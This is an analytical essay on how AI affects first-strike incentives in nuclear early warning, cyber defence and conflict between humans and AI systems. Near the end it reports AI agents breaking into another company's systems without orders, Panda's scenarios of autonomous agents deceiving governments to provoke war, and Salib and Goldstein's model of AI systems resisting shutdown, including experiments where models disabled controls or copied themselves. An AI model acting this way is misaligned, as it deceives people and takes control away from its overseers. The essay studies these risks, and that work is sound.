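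Fear of such tracking could be dangerous even if nobody attacked. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), quoting the researcher Edward Geist, warned that a system able to see everything might convince a rival that a first strike could destroy its whole force. The rival would then look for some way to restore the balance, whatever the risk.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, take the tracking argument seriously but point out that a disarming strike needs the targets' locations in real time. Sinking every submarine can also be much harder than sinking any one of them. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and the attacker's chance of sinking each one is independent of the others. If that chance is 50%, the attacker has a 3% chance of sinking all five. If it is 90%, the chance of sinking all five is 59%, which leaves a 41% chance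 that at least one survives to retaliate. The attacker needs about a 99% chance against each submarine to have a 95% chance of sinking them all. The chances may not be independent, however, because a new way of detecting submarines could expose all five at once, and a good countermeasure could hide them all.

The 2026 war with Iran offers some evidence about mobile missiles. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), AI helped American and Israeli forces analyse hundreds of thousands of moving parts, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran still fired thousands of drones and missiles. Iranian crews then raced to launch hidden weapons before American drones found them.

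That falls far short of destroying a nuclear force in the first hour. But an attacker would have far fewer targets to find if the nuclear arsenal were small, and the war provides no evidence about finding submarines.

Governments may overestimate these abilities. AI Frontiers compares the common belief that AI favours whoever strikes first to the pre-1914 faith in the offensive. A state that wrongly thinks its missiles are vulnerable has the same reason to lower its warning threshold as one whose missiles are.

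Horowitz and colleagues expect that the more a state doubts it could retaliate after an attack, the riskier the automation it will accept. The United States can be cautious because its submarines are hard to find. If they are right, the most dangerous systems will appear in the countries that most fear a first strike, and those countries' opponents will have good reason to worry about false alarms.

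### Better warning of what?

Horowitz and colleagues, citing Lora Saalman's work, wrote in 2019 that American officials worried mainly about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more about missed attacks. The Chinese officials doubted that their early-warning systems would detect a sudden strike by stealthy weapons, and China was investing in AI partly to identify such a strike and respond faster. Two countries could therefore use the same detector differently, one to dismiss more false alarms and the other to catch more faint signs of attack.

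In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who worked on nuclear arms control, says that AI will greatly help early warning. He says it should be used throughout nuclear command and control, except in the decision to use the weapons.

The case for using AI to detect missiles is stronger than the case for using it to predict attacks. Missile tests and space launches provide many examples of launches, but no country has carried out a nuclear first strike against a nuclear-armed opponent, so there are no examples of the preparations for one. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a machine-learning system could at best flag unusual activity.

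They also note that a country preparing to strike first might look much like one preparing to launch its missiles because it expects to be attacked. AI could detect all these preparations correctly and a government could still not know the reason for them, like Schelling's householder, who sees that the burglar has raised his gun but doesn't know why.

An opponent can also deceive the detector. Carefully altered data can make neural networks, which underlie most recent progress in AI, give wrong answers with high confidence. A state could use this to hide an attack, or a third party could fake one, like the outsider in Schelling's story of the two watchmen.

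Some errors depend on how a machine presents its measurements. In 1983 Petrov's screen showed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had only detected flashes of light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display reading "flash" would have been more accurate. The operator would need longer to interpret it, which is a drawback when a missile may arrive within minutes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

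The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks objects in the sky and classifies them as friendly or hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, the system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on a Patriot unit's radar. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both men in the jet. In April, another unit shot down an American navy fighter that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

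People had the final authority to fire in both cases. Army investigators blamed *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over other evidence, and described a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army has since trained Patriot operators on these and similar situations.

In flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues describe, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes than people without one. They missed problems that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its advice even when their training suggested it was wrong. Other experiments found the opposite problem. After seeing a mistake, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person.

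Taken together, these findings suggest that operators will trust a warning system too much after years without a failure and too little after a false alarm. An improvement in the machine could then make matters worse. Suppose an old system produces ten serious false alarms over its lifetime and its operators recognise 95% of them, so they believe an average of half an alarm. A new system produces only two, but the operators have come to trust it and recognise only half of them. They now believe one false alarm on average, twice as many as before. The new system is safer only if they still catch more than three in four. (These rates are invented.)

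AI Frontiers argues that political leaders will neither hand nuclear decisions to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgement, because they are too confident in themselves and too attached to their power. The argument is convincing that leaders will keep the authority to give the order, but less convincing that AI won't shape what they believe when they give it. The Patriot crews also kept their authority, but they fired because the machine reported an incoming missile and they had little time to check the report by other means. A president would receive a conclusion that had passed through several computers and officers, and might not know which parts of it came from AI.

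The Patriot shootdowns are only limited evidence about nuclear war. A Patriot crew was protecting itself and risked shooting down one aircraft by mistake. The American officers who judged the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had other sensors to consult and knew that a mistake could start a nuclear war. The shootdowns, like the Soviet attack on the Korean airliner in 1983, are better evidence about conventional air defence, where a mistake could still start a fight between two nuclear powers.

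### Minutes gained and minutes lost

American commanders have traditionally expected to have 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response. AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around radars and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. It adds that leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first few days and later rejected them.

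Soviet leaders already feared such short warnings from the Pershing II missiles. Satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches a glide weapon, but confirmation from ground radars arrives late. This delay is a serious loss because officers ended the American false alarms by checking one kind of sensor against another.

Automation could return some of this time. Horowitz and colleagues argue that if computers transmit orders faster, leaders can wait longer before giving them. After the Cold War, for example, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, and their leaders were probably more willing to do so because computers could reportedly restore the targets in ten seconds. But automation can also remove steps at which someone might have noticed a mistake. Russian missiles were also reportedly programmed to return to their wartime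 targets if someone launched them without a flight plan, which would make an accidental launch much more likely to start a war.

### What Perimeter was for

A government that is sure it can retaliate needs fewer of those minutes. The Soviet Union apparently built Perimeter, a system for transmitting launch orders after an attack, to provide that assurance. Former Soviet officers give differing accounts of it, and some say it never entered service. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct it roughly as follows.

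Leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. A network of sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions. If it detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to stop arrived within a set period of between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could then fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

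The Soviet Union did not tell the Americans about it, which would make no sense if it was meant to deter them. According to the former officers, it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, so that they would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning.

Suppose, for illustration, that launching on a false alarm would do a country 100 units of harm, because it would start a nuclear war, and that waiting through a real attack would do 20 more units of harm than launching at once. Its leaders should launch only if they are more than 83% sure that the alarm is real. If Perimeter reduces the added harm of waiting from 20 units to 2, they should launch only if they are more than 98% sure.

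This benefit comes with a new danger, because the system could misread events its designers didn't foresee. If a terrorist exploded a single bomb in Moscow during a crisis, the blast might both trigger the sensors and cut off the General Staff. The officers in the bunker would then have to work out who was responsible with very little information.

Perimeter is the best example of automation that makes a first strike less tempting, and it didn't need modern AI. Horowitz and colleagues thought machine learning was too easy to fool to be used in nuclear operations, while older systems that follow fixed rules are more predictable in familiar conditions. A country with submarines that can survive an attack and receive orders afterwards gets much of the same assurance that it can retaliate, without giving a machine any part in the decision.

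### Thresholds in software

Secrecy suited Perimeter because Soviet leaders wanted to restrain themselves, but an automated threat meant to deter an opponent can't work if the opponent doesn't know about it. Horowitz and colleagues say that a state that automates its retaliation but can't prove this to its opponent is like a driver in a game of chicken who tears out his steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window. The other driver may not swerve, because he doesn't know that the first driver no longer can.

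An opponent also can't see how much evidence a program requires before it recommends an attack, and the owner could change that requirement overnight. British leaders had the same problem in July 1914, when they didn't know that Russian mobilisation would lead Germany to attack.

Human thresholds for responding to an alarm are also hidden, and often vaguer than a program's. A commander may not know how he will react until he hears an alarm, whereas a program's owner can at least test it on records of past false alarms. Two governments could tell each other which events their systems would ignore, though each would have to trust the other to describe its software honestly. The greater loss from automation may be human hesitation. In June 1980, duty officers doubted a false alarm because the numbers on their screens kept changing, a sign nobody had told them to look for.

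When both sides automate their responses, the systems may escalate in ways that neither side intended, as they did in the RAND wargame. According to AI Frontiers, opposing military AI systems will probably first meet in a real confrontation, because no government will reveal its system beforehand.

Even when responses are fast, a disturbance dies out if each response is weaker than the one before. If each is instead 10% stronger, the exchange spirals, and the twentieth response is almost seven times as strong as the action that started it. Diplomats have nearly three weeks to notice and intervene before that point if people take a day over each response, but only twenty minutes if machines take a minute.

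Either side could require a person to approve each step, but in a conventional battle it may then lose to an opponent that doesn't wait for approval. Both sides might gladly agree to slow down, but neither could easily check whether the other had done so.

Software also affects the basic chance of attack. In 2007 a programming fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line. An unmanned aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could fail in the same way, or hackers could take control of it. But automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and Horowitz and colleagues think it could also help prevent accidental and unauthorised launches. Armed forces, though, have less opportunity to learn from experience than airlines, which fly every day and investigate every crash.

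### Uses and commitments in late 2026

The United States seems to have been in no hurry to put AI into its nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers both opportunities and risks. They found that the subject was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and had used it for planning and analysis in Iran.

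Less is known about China. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is mildly reassuring, but a military is unlikely to publicize its most secret nuclear projects.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) saw benefits in uses such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, but thought that some of the risks came from the nature of machine learning itself. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (October 2026) warned that existing AI could cause a nuclear war by worsening people's mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Despite their opposite titles, this essay and the one in AI Frontiers largely agree. They expect people to make the decision and warn that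 AI could lead them to make it badly.

Governments' promises mostly concern who makes the decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls in ChinaTalk that when he first suggested such a pledge in 2021, defence officials wondered why anyone would hand the decision to AI. Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge later in 2022. In 2025, Futurism quoted Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on how to use AI in nuclear command.

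China took longer to persuade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. But that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

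In ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House senior director for arms control, describes this as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, and he is careful not to call it an agreement. It also covers less than the American pledge, because it doesn't mention the information that leaders rely on, which was the source of the Patriot crews' mistakes.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which the White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government used "AI". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported experts' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a specialist on China and technology policy, expected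 it to cover AI agents that break into computers in the other country. He said the two governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of any incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

The channel could help if a malfunctioning program entered one country's nuclear command network and that country mistook it for the start of an attack. Like the Cold War hotline, it would probably be too slow to help with a false alarm of a missile attack. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

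Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for AI to remain under human control.

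The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further the next day. He said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to conventional war, where armed forces use AI much more.

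But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He also said researchers still lacked concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start a war.

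A rule that only requires a human to be involved would have permitted both Patriot shootdowns. A more useful rule would specify what the person must check before acting, for example that a second kind of sensor with separate software shows the same attack. Neither government could easily verify that the other was following it. But a country whose weapons can survive a first strike could adopt the rule alone, because it would lose little by taking time to check.

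## AI defenders of computer networks and first strikes among AI agents

Armed forces mostly want a person to approve an attack, but the owners of computer networks have let software act alone for decades. Antivirus programs isolate suspicious files and firewalls drop suspicious connections before anyone looks at them. AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could do much more, including breaking into the computers an attack seems to come from.

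A first strike in a network means disabling an opponent's ability to attack before the opponent acts. The striker might wipe the servers the opponent works from, or close the hidden routes the opponent has opened into other systems. If the opponent relies on AI agents, the striker might shut them down, or take them over by planting false instructions in the data they read. Reciprocal fear can arise even between agents that feel nothing, as long as each becomes more likely to attack when it estimates that the other will.

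### Surprise without disarmament

Many cyber attacks work only while the victim doesn't know about them. An attacker who gets in through a flaw in a program loses that route once the victim repairs the flaw, and a victim with enough warning can unplug the machine. Surprise is therefore valuable, though not always essential. Russian hackers, for example, cut off electricity in Ukraine twice.

But a successful surprise attack may not disarm the victim. A hacker who loses a server can rent another, whereas an air force needs years to replace bombers destroyed on the runway. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers how AI might change 66 existing arguments about cyber conflict. He expects AI to help hackers rebuild faster, although they may still need time to create convincing false accounts and identities. The victim can also keep copies of its tools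 in other countries or retaliate with missiles.

Suppose an opponent keeps copies of its attack tools at ten sites and a strike has a 90% chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all ten is only about 35% if the sites fail independently, but it could be close to 90% if they all run the same defensive AI with the same flaw. Lohn warns that a few AI products could come to write or defend much of the world's software, so that one weakness exposes many targets. The makers of these products could reduce this danger by instructing them to vary what they do.

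A strike does little to protect someone who attacks out of fear if the opponent can retaliate within hours. Such a strike can still be very useful at the start of a conventional war, when a few hours without radar or radio could decide a battle.

### Routes that may not last

A hidden route into an opponent's network may disappear at any time, because the owner may find it, another hacker may expose it, or a routine update may remove the flaw. Attackers often describe the resulting pressure to act as "use it or lose it". Lohn thinks AI could increase this pressure by making such routes disappear sooner, or relieve it by helping attackers find new ones faster.

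The table shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a state in a crisis has one working route into its rival's network and is deciding whether to use it now or wait four weeks. The figures are invented and based on the assumption that the chance of a route failing is the same every day, as is the chance of a replacement turning up.

| How long a route lasts on average | How long a replacement takes on average | Chance of having a route after four weeks |
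|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 84% |
| 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 19% |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 51% |
| 2 weeks | 1 day | 93% |

If AI helps defenders find flaws ten times faster and does nothing for attackers, the state will probably lose its chance if it waits. If AI speeds up both sides equally, waiting is still riskier than before. The pressure to strike falls below its original level only when attackers can replace a route much faster than defenders can close one. Nobody knows which of these cases AI will bring about, and the answer may differ between a well-defended military network and a neglected water company.

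This pressure comes from a closing window of opportunity, so a rival who knows about it has a reason to be afraid.

Lohn expects surprise to remain valuable unless AI makes attackers so dominant that they could succeed even after announcing their targets, and he thinks it is far from clear that AI will do this. He adds that faster preparation gives the victim less warning. Political tension would still be visible, since AI does little to speed up public quarrels or the movement of troops.

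### Do cyber attacks lead to war?

Robert Jervis returned to the subject of first strikes late in his career with Jason Healey, who had helped set up an American military cyber command in 1998. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that cyber attacks tend to calm disputes in quiet times and inflame them in acute crises.

A cyber attack may calm a crisis by letting a leader respond without killing anyone. For example, after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people, but allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond violently.

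In an acute crisis, leaders may expect war whatever they do. A cyber attack then looks like an easy way to blind the other side's forces, and leaders who wait risk losing access to its networks or being hit first. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to open a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous". Healey and Jervis compare the danger to the mobilisation timetables of 1914. They think the danger depends on whether leaders believe a cyber attack could be decisive, and hardly on whether it really could be.

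In a survey, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after a physical attack that did the same damage. Some found this reassuring, and it may keep small incidents small, but an enemy could also take it as a sign that a large cyber attack would go unpunished.

The record so far favours the calming effect. When Healey and Jervis wrote, no state was publicly known to have answered another state's cyber attack with armed force. In the nearest case, Israel bombed a building used by hackers from Hamas, which is not a state, after a warning that allowed people to leave. According to the Atlantic Council, war games, statistics, surveys and case studies have found little support for the common assumption that cyber operations cause escalation. One study of rival states, described in a review by the Institute for Defense Analyses, concluded that cyber operations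 had tended to give great powers a way to influence an adversary without military force.

This evidence is good for ordinary rivalry but weak for a severe crisis between great powers, the situation that matters most here. The predicted reversal in such a crisis remains untested. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, point out that the great powers have recently avoided attacking each other directly by any means, so their restraint in cyberspace may only reflect a calm period. The record is also incomplete, because states keep many attacks and reprisals secret, sometimes even from their own senior officials.

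Cyber conflict has grown. The United States' central cyber force had about 25 people in 1998, over 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018. Some of this growth reflects people's greater dependence on computers, but Healey and Jervis argue that states have also become bolder with old techniques. In 2008 foreign hackers stole documents from American presidential campaigns and kept them private, while in 2016 Russia published what it had stolen.

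### Blocking and striking back

A defender that discovers an intruder can block it by closing the connection, repairing the flaw or unplugging the machine. None of this harms anyone else's network, so others have no reason to fear a defender that does it too readily. A defender that strikes back breaks into the machines that seem to be the source of the attack and disables them, so its false alarms harm other people's networks.

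In Schelling's warning model, a false alarm can provoke a side into attacking, but a defender that can only block has no way to attack. Two such defenders could react to the faintest sign of an intrusion without giving each other a reason to strike first. If both can also strike back, each one's nervousness makes the other less safe, and the fear multiplier applies again.

Hasty blocking harms mainly the defender and its own users. Lohn notes that a defensive agent might wrongly stop programs, disconnect systems or wipe computers. An attacker might even trick the agent into doing this damage.

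Passive defence can also hasten an attack that someone was already planning, because the attacker has to exploit a flaw before the defender repairs it. This is a reason to repair flaws in quiet times instead of waiting for a crisis. Repairs don't create reciprocal fear, since the attacker is afraid of losing an opportunity, not of being attacked.

The two kinds of defence can be hard to tell apart from outside. A defender may enter a rival's network only to watch for preparations, but the rival sees an intruder who could do damage at any moment. Lohn suggests that a victim who captures an AI agent might be able to test what would make it attack, which could reveal more about its purpose than ordinary malware does. Such a test would be a little like the inspections Schelling wanted, which let an innocent party prove its innocence, but the agent's owner could change its instructions afterwards.

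American law has long prohibited unauthorised access to other people's computers, so private companies can't freely strike back. Governments have more freedom. Since 2018 the American military has followed a strategy of *persistent engagement*, continually disrupting its adversaries' cyber operations, often inside their networks. Supporters of the strategy expect the two sides to learn each other's limits and settle into a stable rivalry.

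Healey and Snyder see no sign of this after eight years. They find no obvious reduction in hostile activity, and they doubt that rivals can learn limits from each other when each considers its own intrusions acceptable and the other's treacherous. They favour building better defences. They note that one of the steepest falls in hostile activity followed political pressure on China in 2013 over the theft of trade secrets, rather than a military operation. However, adversaries might have attacked even more without persistent engagement, and nobody can observe what would have happened.

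### A hundred defenders who can strike back

Schelling's models have two sides, but a computer network may contain thousands of defenders. Suppose 100 organisations each use an AI defender that can strike back, and each defender has a 0.1% chance of a mistaken strike in a given month. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken strike that month is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 defenders it is about 63%, even though each defender's own risk is still 0.1%.

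If all 100 defenders use the same software and a single fault sets them off together, the monthly chance of any mistaken strike is only 0.1%, but when the fault occurs, there are 100 strikes at once. Over a thousand months, this produces about 100 mistaken strikes on average, the same as if the defenders failed independently. Engineers could investigate scattered strikes and learn from them, but 100 simultaneous strikes could look like the start of a war.

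A mistaken strike may also provoke others, because the victim may retaliate or hit an innocent third party. If each strike leads to an average of 0.5 more, one mistake results in two strikes in total. If each leads to 0.9 more, the total is ten. If each leads to more than one, the number of strikes keeps growing until the defenders run out of targets or somebody switches them off.

Having more defenders does not necessarily make each one more afraid. In a network of 100, if each mistake hits another defender at random, a given defender has about a 0.1% chance per month of being the first victim. Striking first would hardly help, because disabling one other defender would remove only about one ninety-ninth of that risk. The risk to the whole network can therefore be serious even though no defender has a good reason to strike first. Reciprocal fear is more likely between two large rivals that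 each see the other as the probable attacker.

The owners also have little incentive to fix the problem alone. Like Schelling's two watchmen in the dark building, each benefits from a quick response while the others bear most of the risk.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had ordered the attack, and several days passed before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

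The agents had no reason to fear an attack from Hugging Face. In Schelling's terms, the intrusion belongs to the basic chance of attack, along with accidents and madness. It also shows how long it can take to identify an attacker. An automated defender that struck back within seconds would have chosen its target days before anyone knew who was responsible. It might have hit a bystander, because attackers often work through other people's computers.

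AI could make it easier or harder to identify an attacker. Lohn expects it to be good at finding similarities that people would miss between attacks. It may also be good at imitating a known group of hackers, and if many attackers use the same AI tools, their attacks will look alike. Motives and political tensions will still provide clues, though in a crisis they may point to the wrong suspect.

Two American technology companies could resolve such an incident without much danger, but that would be harder for two nuclear powers that already expected the worst of each other. A *catalytic* war is one that a third party provokes between two nuclear states. Strategists have usually imagined the third party as a smaller state or a terrorist group, but *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) argues that it could be an AI agent.

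He is mainly concerned with *self-sovereign* AI, systems that could earn enough money to pay for their own computing and keep running without human help. They would be harder to shut down than a model on one company's servers. Such an agent could cause trouble without touching a nuclear system or wanting a war. During a crisis, it might break into a sensitive network for its own purposes, and the victim might blame its rival. Even if the victim realised that an AI agent was responsible, it might suspect the rival of controlling the agent.

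In another of Panda's examples, an agent poses online as a human analyst and builds a record of reliable reports about a country's missiles. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the country has moved warheads forward, and the rival's intelligence service believes the evidence because the supposed analyst has never been wrong. An agent might also provoke a crisis deliberately. If two nuclear powers were competing to regulate AI development and their efforts began to affect the computers the agent runs on, it could benefit from a crisis between them.

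Panda presents these as possibilities, and some require several unlikely steps. He admits that the false analyst would have to get past a government that probably has capable AI systems of its own. A third party would also find it harder to start a war between two calm states than between two that already fear each other. With Schelling's original payoffs, a side attacks once it thinks an attack on itself is more than 50% likely. If its estimate starts at 5%, a forged sign must imitate one that is 19 times as likely to appear before a real attack as at other times to raise the estimate to 50%. If the estimate starts at 30%, the sign needs to be only about 2.3 times as likely.

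### Attackers who don't need to be afraid

Some attackers, such as criminals who want money or terrorists who want destruction, will strike even if they don't fear the victim's AI defender. Reassuring them, for example by giving up the ability to strike back, would not stop them. The victim could stop them only by blocking their attacks or getting the police to catch them.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers both lone attackers and rivals. He suggests that some future level of technology may make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless the world becomes much better at controlling individuals and states. In the case he calls "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can achieve it. If one person in ten million wanted this, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them, and none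 would need to be afraid of anyone to attack.

His "safe first strike" case concerns powerful actors who can do enormous harm and have an incentive to do it. For example, an arms race might give a decisive advantage to whoever attacks first. Schelling's gunmen are in this position, but even a side that isn't afraid can be tempted to strike, because an attacker suffers little if it destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate.

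So far, AI agents in computer networks fit this case poorly. A first strike is safe only if it reaches every copy of the opponent's tools and the opponent can't retaliate by other means. Cyber attacks have also done less damage than ordinary weapons. Healey and Snyder think AI makes mutually assured destruction by cyber attack slightly more plausible, but still unlikely. The danger would grow if armies or power grids came to depend on a few AI systems with the same weaknesses, particularly if people could no longer run those armies or grids by hand.

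### Humans and AI systems as threats to each other

The two sides might also be humans and the AI systems themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model a conflict between humanity and AI systems that are about as capable as people and have goals their owners don't want. Each side can ignore the other or attack. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

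| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The argument for these payoffs begins with a company's incentive to replace an AI system that only partly shares its goals, which it can legally do. A system that would fail to achieve its goals if replaced has a reason to resist. In experiments, some models that learned they would be replaced tried to disable the controls on them or copy themselves to another server. If an AI system harmed people to avoid being shut down, governments would help the company, so the system might try to disable those governments too. Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side would aim to defeat the other permanently, because an incomplete attack invites a counterattack.

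This is a prisoner's dilemma rather than reciprocal fear in the strict sense, because each side does better by attacking even if it is certain the other won't. It would become reciprocal fear if a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000. Both sides would then prefer peace, and each would attack only if it thought the other was more than one-third likely to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the situation could be a stag hunt or a game of chicken, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

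They doubt that threats would help, because an AI system that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose. A promise never to shut it down would be hard to believe. They propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Humans might then, for example, trade computing power for a cancer treatment, and the prospect of many such trades would make peace more valuable than victory.

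Suppose trade raises the value of peace for each side from 3,000 to 6,000 (an invented figure) and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The game becomes a stag hunt, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium, and each side attacks if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. If trade raises the value of peace to 20,000, that threshold rises to about 94%. Trade therefore replaces greed with reciprocal fear as the motive for attacking, and that fear becomes less dangerous as the gains from trade grow. Trade would not stop an attack that began with a false alarm.

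The model treats humanity as one player and AI systems as another, which is a weakness because companies and governments disagree and AI systems may have different goals. Salib and Goldstein reply that many copies of one system could act together if they shared a goal and could coordinate. They also note that a company that shuts down a system keeps most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk of retaliation, so the company may act more rashly than humanity as a whole would want.

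A second weakness is that "attack" covers everything from retiring an old program to a war for control of the world. Companies routinely retire AI systems, yet in the model doing so leads to total conflict. This assumption is more believable for a system that could plausibly win. A weak system can't resist, and an overwhelmingly strong one might not need to bargain, so the model applies only to systems in between.

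The ability to retaliate could also change the result, as Salib and Goldstein admit. An AI system with copies running in many places would be hard to disarm, so humans would gain less by attacking it suddenly, and it would have less reason to rush. But a system that has not yet spread has little time to do so before its owner can shut it down, and the owner has little time to stop it. Both would have a reason to move quickly, even if they could have coexisted later.
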